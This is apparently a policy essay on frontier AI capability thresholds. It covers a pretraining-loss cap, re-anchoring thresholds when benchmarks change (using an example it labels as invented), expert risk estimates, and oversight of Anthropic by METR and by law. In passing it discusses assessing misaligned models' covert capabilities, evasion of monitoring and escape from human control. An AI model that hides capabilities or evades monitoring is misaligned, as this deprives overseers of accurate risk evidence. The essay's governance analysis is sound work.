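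Over the same period, the best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52 percent, so progress would have continued at about half the pace with no improvement in loss. Given the uncertainty in both numbers, the share could be anywhere from 35 to 75 percent.

That 6.9 is the drift of a fixed limit. Suppose the best model has an ECI of 160 when the companies adopt a limit at its current loss:

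| Years later | Best model allowed | Best model without a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 167 | 173 |
| 2 | 174 | 187 |
| 3 | 181 | 200 |

To hold ability at 160 ECI points, the companies would have to raise the minimum loss every year. If cutting loss by 0.1 added 20 ECI points, for example, they would have to raise the minimum by about 0.035 a year. A company whose model only just met the minimum one year would have to train its next model to predict text worse than the last, which it would probably resist.

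The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the steep recent fall in OpenAI's chart might be a measurement artifact, and critics noted that newer models train more heavily on code, which is what OpenAI measures. Ivanov got much the same drift from web text as from code, so the choice of text is less of a worry for the drift estimate, but OpenAI's own curve could still have the problem.

Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models such as GPT and Claude, whose base models outsiders cannot test. Their developers may get more, or less, out of reinforcement learning than open-weight developers do. Kaplan's figures suggest that the drift can be much faster, since o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o on AECI at almost the same loss, and OpenAI released it within a year of GPT-4o. But AECI is a different index, and such fast drift may not happen again, because OpenAI first made reasoning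 models work that year.

A cap would also change how companies behave. The models in the study came from developers who were free to improve pretraining. If they weren't, they would put more money and talent into other methods, and the drift would probably speed up unless those methods ran into diminishing returns. Ivanov therefore concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

### Is half a slowdown worth having?

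Larsen, Lifland and Westover, who write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think the cap would be good but worse than other ways of slowing AI down. They believe companies should slow down now because safety methods, security and society are not ready for AI that improves itself. They think almost any limit that takes effect soon would help, so it matters little to them that nobody knows what a loss of 0.70 means. Someone who wanted the cap to mark a particular danger would have to judge it much more harshly.

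Larsen and colleagues' main additional worry is overhang, which is progress that companies discover but do not use. If pretraining algorithms became three times as efficient each year during a two-year cap, a company could train a model with nine times its earlier effective compute on the day the cap ended, and years of progress might arrive at once. The same could happen if a spy stole the algorithms or one company broke the agreement. Larsen and colleagues would like the cap much more if it also restricted research into better algorithms.

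The alternatives have overhangs too. If companies moved computing power away from making AI more capable, they could later move it back. If they had to wait a set time before using each new model, they would have stronger models ready for release when the rule ended. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Manheim, prefers limits on computing power because they slow the research itself. Stein-Perlman also doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, which would be a problem for any limit that lasts until monitoring improves.

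Larsen and colleagues accept that the cap is incomplete and can be gamed, but expect auditors to catch the worst abuses and companies to improve the rules over time. They want a reasonable third party to judge compliance. With one in place, their case for starting with an imperfect limit is fairly strong, because the cap could slow progress substantially even on Ivanov's estimate. Open-weight models would need about 2.9 years to gain 20 ECI points at a fixed loss, instead of 1.5. Kaplan's objection would outweigh that benefit only if ability gained through reinforcement learning is considerably more dangerous than the same ability gained through pretraining, and nobody has published a measurement of that.

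Kaplan proposes tracking loss together with the finished model's overall ability, its skill at evading monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. A limit on overall ability would have caught o3. But developers would have to measure that ability with benchmarks, so they would again need good elicitation, uncontaminated questions and a way to link each new test to the last.

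## How would a threshold be re-anchored, and who should approve it?

If the tests change, someone has to reset the capability limit based on them. A lender can reset a credit score cutoff by counting defaults. An AI developer has to find other evidence that the new limit represents the same risk as the old one, and convince outsiders that it hasn't simply loosened the limit for its next model.

### What a line could rest on

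Counting actual harm would be the most convincing method, but catastrophes are too rare. A lender that makes 10,000 loans at a score where 3.2 percent of borrowers default will see about 320 defaults, and chance will seldom change that number by more than 35, so a doubling of the default rate would be obvious. But if AI models at a certain threshold create a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, there is a 90 percent chance that ten years will pass without one. If the true risk is only 0.1 percent a year, that chance is 99 percent, so a decade without a catastrophe does little to show whether the risk is 1 percent or 0.1 percent. Ruling out a 1 percent risk with 95 percent confidence would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and developers replace their models within months. Supervisors who counted catastrophes the way defaults are counted under the Basel rules would almost never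 notice that a threshold had become too lax.

Smaller incidents, such as successful hacks and failures of safeguards, are common enough to count. A rising count can show that a threshold is too high, though the count may be low only because nobody noticed the incidents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, notes that Anthropic overlooked a gap in its filters for eleven months. After disclosing the gap, the company raised its rating of the earlier risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

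Developers could instead describe an event that a model must not make possible, much as S&P describes the recession that a borrower of each grade should survive. The Frontier Model Forum calls this an outcome-based threshold. The developer names an intolerable outcome, writes scenarios that could lead to it, and tests whether a model could "uniquely enable" one of them. When the tests are no longer informative, the developer can write new ones for the same scenario. However, requiring that a model "uniquely" enable a scenario makes the threshold depend on a moving baseline again, because the model stops meeting that condition once a rival's model can do the same.

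A developer can also rely on a written argument that outsiders review. Anthropic's August report builds its case about misaligned AI from eight claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Reviewers can challenge each claim separately, but the strength of the whole argument is hard to judge. If the conclusion needed all eight claims, and each had an independent 95 percent chance of being true, the conclusion would have only a 66 percent chance of being true. Anthropic's case may be stronger than that because some of its claims back one another up, or weaker if several share a mistaken assumption.

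Estimating the probability of harm would put different tests and dangers in the same unit. Some researchers have tried to derive such estimates from test scores.

### From a test score to a probability

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, started from a scenario in which criminals break into a large American company. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, a French nonprofit. They divided the scenario into six quantities:

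expected yearly loss = groups of attackers × attempts per group × chance of getting in × chance that the malware works × chance of reaching the goal × damage per attack

The study estimated only the malware step. Professional forecasters had put that step's chance of success at 25 percent without AI. The researchers then showed cybersecurity experts five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, in order of difficulty. The fastest human teams had needed from 7 minutes to five and a half hours per task. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest one a model could solve and estimated the criminals' chance of success with that model's help. They discussed their answers in two groups, then revised them.

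The estimates were 30 to 35 percent with the models of the time and 40 to 65 percent with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 has since solved nearly all of Cybench when allowed 30 attempts per task, so the higher range may now apply. This is uncertain because the question didn't specify whether a model had to solve a task consistently or just once.

The two groups also disagreed widely. For a task that had taken the best human team about four hours, the three experts whose answers counted in one group gave 55, 60 and 60 percent, and the two in the other both gave 33. The optimists about defense argued that real malware involves many interconnected problems, unlike a self-contained puzzle, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. The other group thought that many criminals have limited skills and would gain a lot. If the other five quantities stay the same,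 the expected loss rises by about a third on the lower estimate and more than doubles on the higher one. A developer with a threshold of "twice the loss without AI" would therefore exceed it on the higher estimate but not on the lower one.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of this pilot. Experts had 15 minutes per task, and some felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the tasks kept getting harder. Only seven people answered every question, and the researchers excluded two of them for misunderstanding what was asked. The disagreement among experts is a bigger problem than the small sample, because adding more experts would not necessarily resolve it. The researchers conclude that building more such puzzles won't help and that the field needs tests closer to real attacks.

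SaferAI's later work, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), deals with the shortage of experts by simulating them. Because one complete risk model can take specialists up to a month of part-time work, the researchers give a language model the profiles of different experts, ask it for an estimate in each role and average the results. Their checks included whether the simulated experts recognized harder tasks and whether their estimates moved in the right direction when the attacker or the defender became stronger. An estimator that doubled every probability could pass both checks. Averaging also hides disagreement. In the pilot study, the five answers for the four-hour task average 48 percent, although none of the five was 48 percent.

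The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity around the start of 2025. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. With stronger safeguards on AI models and on the sale of synthetic DNA, the estimate fell back to 0.4 percent. A threshold needs this kind of link between a score and a risk, although no record of epidemics can confirm the numbers. Most of the experts expected AI to take years to reach that score, but the institute found that a model had reached it within months.

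Such estimates are probably more reliable for comparing two thresholds than for measuring the danger at either. If the same experts judge a model at the old threshold and a model at the new one, any tendency to overestimate will affect both answers.

### An invented line, moved step by step

Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards once a model solves 40 percent of a set of 200 hacking tasks. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

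The developer begins by writing down what the 40 percent threshold stands for. It describes criminals with ordinary programming skills who spend up to $50 on AI per task and attack mid-sized companies with standard defenses. Without AI, 10 percent of their attacks succeed. Experts estimated that a model able to solve 40 percent of the tasks would raise this to 20 percent, and the developer decided that a doubling was too much. The developer also records the agent software, the number of attempts and how it treats runs in which the model cheats.

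The developer also keeps three older models in working order. A year later, new models solve nearly all the old tasks, so it writes 200 harder ones. Testers have meanwhile improved the agent software and now spend $50 per task instead of $5. They run the old models again, first with the new settings and then with the new tasks as well:

| Model | Old tasks, old settings | Old tasks, new settings | New tasks, new settings |
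|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24% | 30% | 12% |
| B | 38% | 46% | 24% |
| C | 52% | 60% | 38% |

These are the same models as last year, so none of the differences is a real gain in ability. Better elicitation raised the scores in the middle column, and harder tasks lowered the scores in the last column.

Better elicitation does not justify raising the threshold. The developer released model B without extra safeguards because it scored 38, below the threshold of 40. With better elicitation, B now scores 46 on the same tasks. The written anchor concerns criminals who can spend $50 per task, and they can get B to solve 46 percent of the tasks, so the first test underestimated B. Raising the threshold by the same eight points, to 48, would exempt B from safeguards that the anchor requires. The threshold on the old tasks therefore stays at 40, and the developer has to add safeguards to a model that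 people are already using.

The harder tasks do require a new number. On the old tasks with the new settings, the threshold of 40 lies five-eighths of the way from A's score of 30 to B's 46. The same point between A's 12 and B's 24 on the new tasks is 19.5, which the developer rounds down to 19. If it had used scores from the old settings, it would have set the threshold at 26, and B would again have fallen below it.

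With 200 tasks, the correct threshold could, by chance, be anywhere from about 14 to 25, so models that score in that range need further testing. The developer should not choose 14 to be safe, because taking the low end every time it changed tests would keep lowering the threshold until it flagged harmless models.

A panel then checks whether a model at the line still carries the same risk. Five experts read the written anchor and estimate how often the criminals would succeed with such a model today. Three answer 14, 15 and 16 percent, because companies now use AI to find and fix their own weaknesses. The other two answer 21 and 24 percent. The average of 18 percent would justify a slightly higher line, but the estimates differ too much for the panel to rely on it, so the panel asks for a trial.

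Hired testers with the skills described in the anchor use model B to attack copies of a typical company network 60 times. B scores 24, a little above the line of 19, so if the testers rarely succeeded, the line could safely rise to at least 24. They succeed 15 times, or 25 percent, with a plausible range of 16 to 37 percent, so the panel has no grounds for raising the line and leaves it at 19. If only three attacks had succeeded, the top of the range would have been 14 percent, and the panel could have raised the line with some confidence.

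The developer tests its new models, D and E, only at this point. It keeps both lines in force for a year. This method avoids the temporary intermediate standard that England created by returning to its old grading standard in two steps.

| Model | Old tasks (line at 40%) | New tasks (line at 19%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 46% | 24% | Above both |
| D | 54% | 32% | Above both |
| E | 37% | 21% | Below the old line, above the new |

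Model E may be good at skills that only the new tasks cover, or the difference may be due to chance. The developer treats E as above the threshold while testers find out which explanation is right.

It publishes both results for every model and the table of re-run scores, but can keep the tasks secret. Without that table, readers would compare D's 32 percent with the 38 percent that the developer reported for B a year earlier and conclude that D was less capable. The published scores show that better elicitation raised the score by 8 points, harder tasks lowered it by 22, and D's greater ability raised it by 8.

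### Telling a correction from a loosening

In this example, the developer lowered the threshold from 40 to 19 without becoming stricter. If it had kept the threshold at 40 on the new tasks, it would have cleared both D and C, even though C was over the threshold from the start. So whether a threshold rises or falls can't show whether a company has loosened its policy.

A list of the saved models whose results change, like a lender's list of swap-ins and swap-outs, is more informative. Moving the line to 26 would loosen the threshold, because it would clear B without any evidence that B is less dangerous than the testers thought. If three of the 60 attacks had succeeded, clearing B would have been a correction. This check requires the developer to have kept its old models, and it can't detect a change that affects only models stronger than those.

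Companies could also adopt rules for changing thresholds, such as requiring stronger evidence for a change that lets more capable models pass. If wrongly clearing a dangerous model does 20 times as much harm as wrongly restricting a harmless one, a developer should make such a change only when it is more than 95 percent sure that the new threshold is safe. The drawback is that thresholds set too strictly would then tend to stay that way. The rule also has to cover test settings, because a developer that isn't allowed to raise its threshold can get the same result by testing with a smaller budget.

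Another rule is to make changes before testing the model they affect. The invented developer did this by calculating its new threshold from models A and B alone. The rule takes little effort to follow and makes it harder to choose a threshold to suit a known score, but a company that tests a model throughout training may have a good idea of the final result long before the official test. Some faults in a test also appear only when a strong model takes it. The company can then correct the test for later models and publish the current model's result with and without the correction.

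The remaining rule is that people with no stake in a model's release should approve the change. Bond rating agencies that depended on issuers' fees had reason to be generous. An AI company's managers have a similar conflict of interest, and costly safeguards make it worse. GovAI reports that Anthropic said it rewrote its policy partly because the old version gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. However, outsiders who lose nothing if a release is late may be too strict, and they usually know less about the model.

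Anthropic's July 2026 revision of its automated-research threshold follows these rules only moderately well. The company published an argument for the change, but no measurement showing that AI progress is less dangerous when its overall pace is steady. The revision took effect on July 8, one week before the date of the models that METR later assessed. This was in advance, but a week is too short to rule out that the company already knew roughly how capable those models were. The policy leaves approval to the company's board, which must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust but does not need its consent.

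The rules work best together. A stricter standard of proof means little if the people judging the evidence want the model released, and an independent panel can't do much if it first hears of a change after the model has failed.

Deciding how much risk is acceptable is separate from converting a threshold to a new set of tasks. In the invented example, experts could work out that 40 on the old tasks matched 19 on the new ones, but they had no special authority to decide that a doubling of successful attacks was too much. The Frontier Model Forum wants a wide range of people to take part in such decisions. A company that changes its mind about acceptable risk should say so instead of presenting the change as a technical correction.

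### Who decides now

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the safety policy, propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them. The same two people normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The company must publish the new version, with a record of the changes, by the day it takes effect, so the public will learn of a changed threshold, but not necessarily in advance. About once a year an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. GovAI describes this arrangement as Anthropic "grading its own homework," though it came to see the new policy more positively than it had at first.

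Outside reviewers have nevertheless found faults. In May 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's summary of its staff survey on automated research had counted a missing answer as a "no". Based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have rejected the company's conclusion that the risk was very low. It agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests.

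In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined another part of Anthropic's risk assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. If they are right, the conclusion that the risk is low will stop being true as the models improve, and Anthropic may not notice.

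This review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that the company redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

Anthropic has since given outsiders more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would work inside the company with access like an employee's and publish their results. The company also requires evaluators to own no shares in it and to be financially and operationally independent of it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions. It used that right heavily in METR's November assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research.

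Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. It takes no cash from those companies for its services, but it confirms that they provide free access and tokens, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, which a bank can't do with its government supervisor.

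The strongest objection is that METR lacks the power to enforce its conclusions. When it found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the research threshold, it could not make the company act as if they had. The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to be candid is weaker, since METR has repeatedly published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to speak of auditing safety claims, because researchers have no settled way to measure the risk that AI systems escape human control. Reviewers of a safety argument have no equivalent of the accounting rules used to check a company's books. Cotra wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that researchers can develop standards. Without agreed methods, a panel considering a threshold may split as SaferAI's experts did.

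The law gives public authorities only limited control over a company's thresholds. California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, lets each large developer write its own. A developer that makes a material change to its published framework needs nobody's approval and has 30 days after the change to publish the new version with a justification. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, such as failing to follow the framework, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company the law counts as large.

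A developer can also keep its legal framework separate from its better-known safety policy. GovAI notes that Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. A change to the Responsible Scaling Policy alone may therefore not trigger the justification that California's SB 53 requires. Nathan Calvin, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), calls the compliance framework weaker and says it contains no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Dario Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility. Calvin also criticized a draft federal bill by Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state law, so SB 53's future depends partly on Congress.

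The European Union has given a public authority direct power over a threshold, though it measures training computation rather than capability. Under the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can change that number to reflect better algorithms or hardware. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if they extend the period.

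The Commission would first have to decide whether the threshold represents the size of the largest training runs or a fixed level of ability. The law aims to cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. If the largest training runs triple in size each year, a threshold that tracks them would rise from 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁵ in two years. But if algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, a threshold that marks the same ability as today would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁴. Both would be faithful updates of the original number, even though they would differ by a factor of 81.

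Anthropic's own policy says that outside bodies would ideally decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate. Until a regulator can do that for capability thresholds, a company could give an independent panel a veto over any threshold change that would clear a saved model the old threshold had flagged. The company could make its thresholds stricter without the panel's approval. It could later abolish the panel, but it would have to publish that as a change to its policy.
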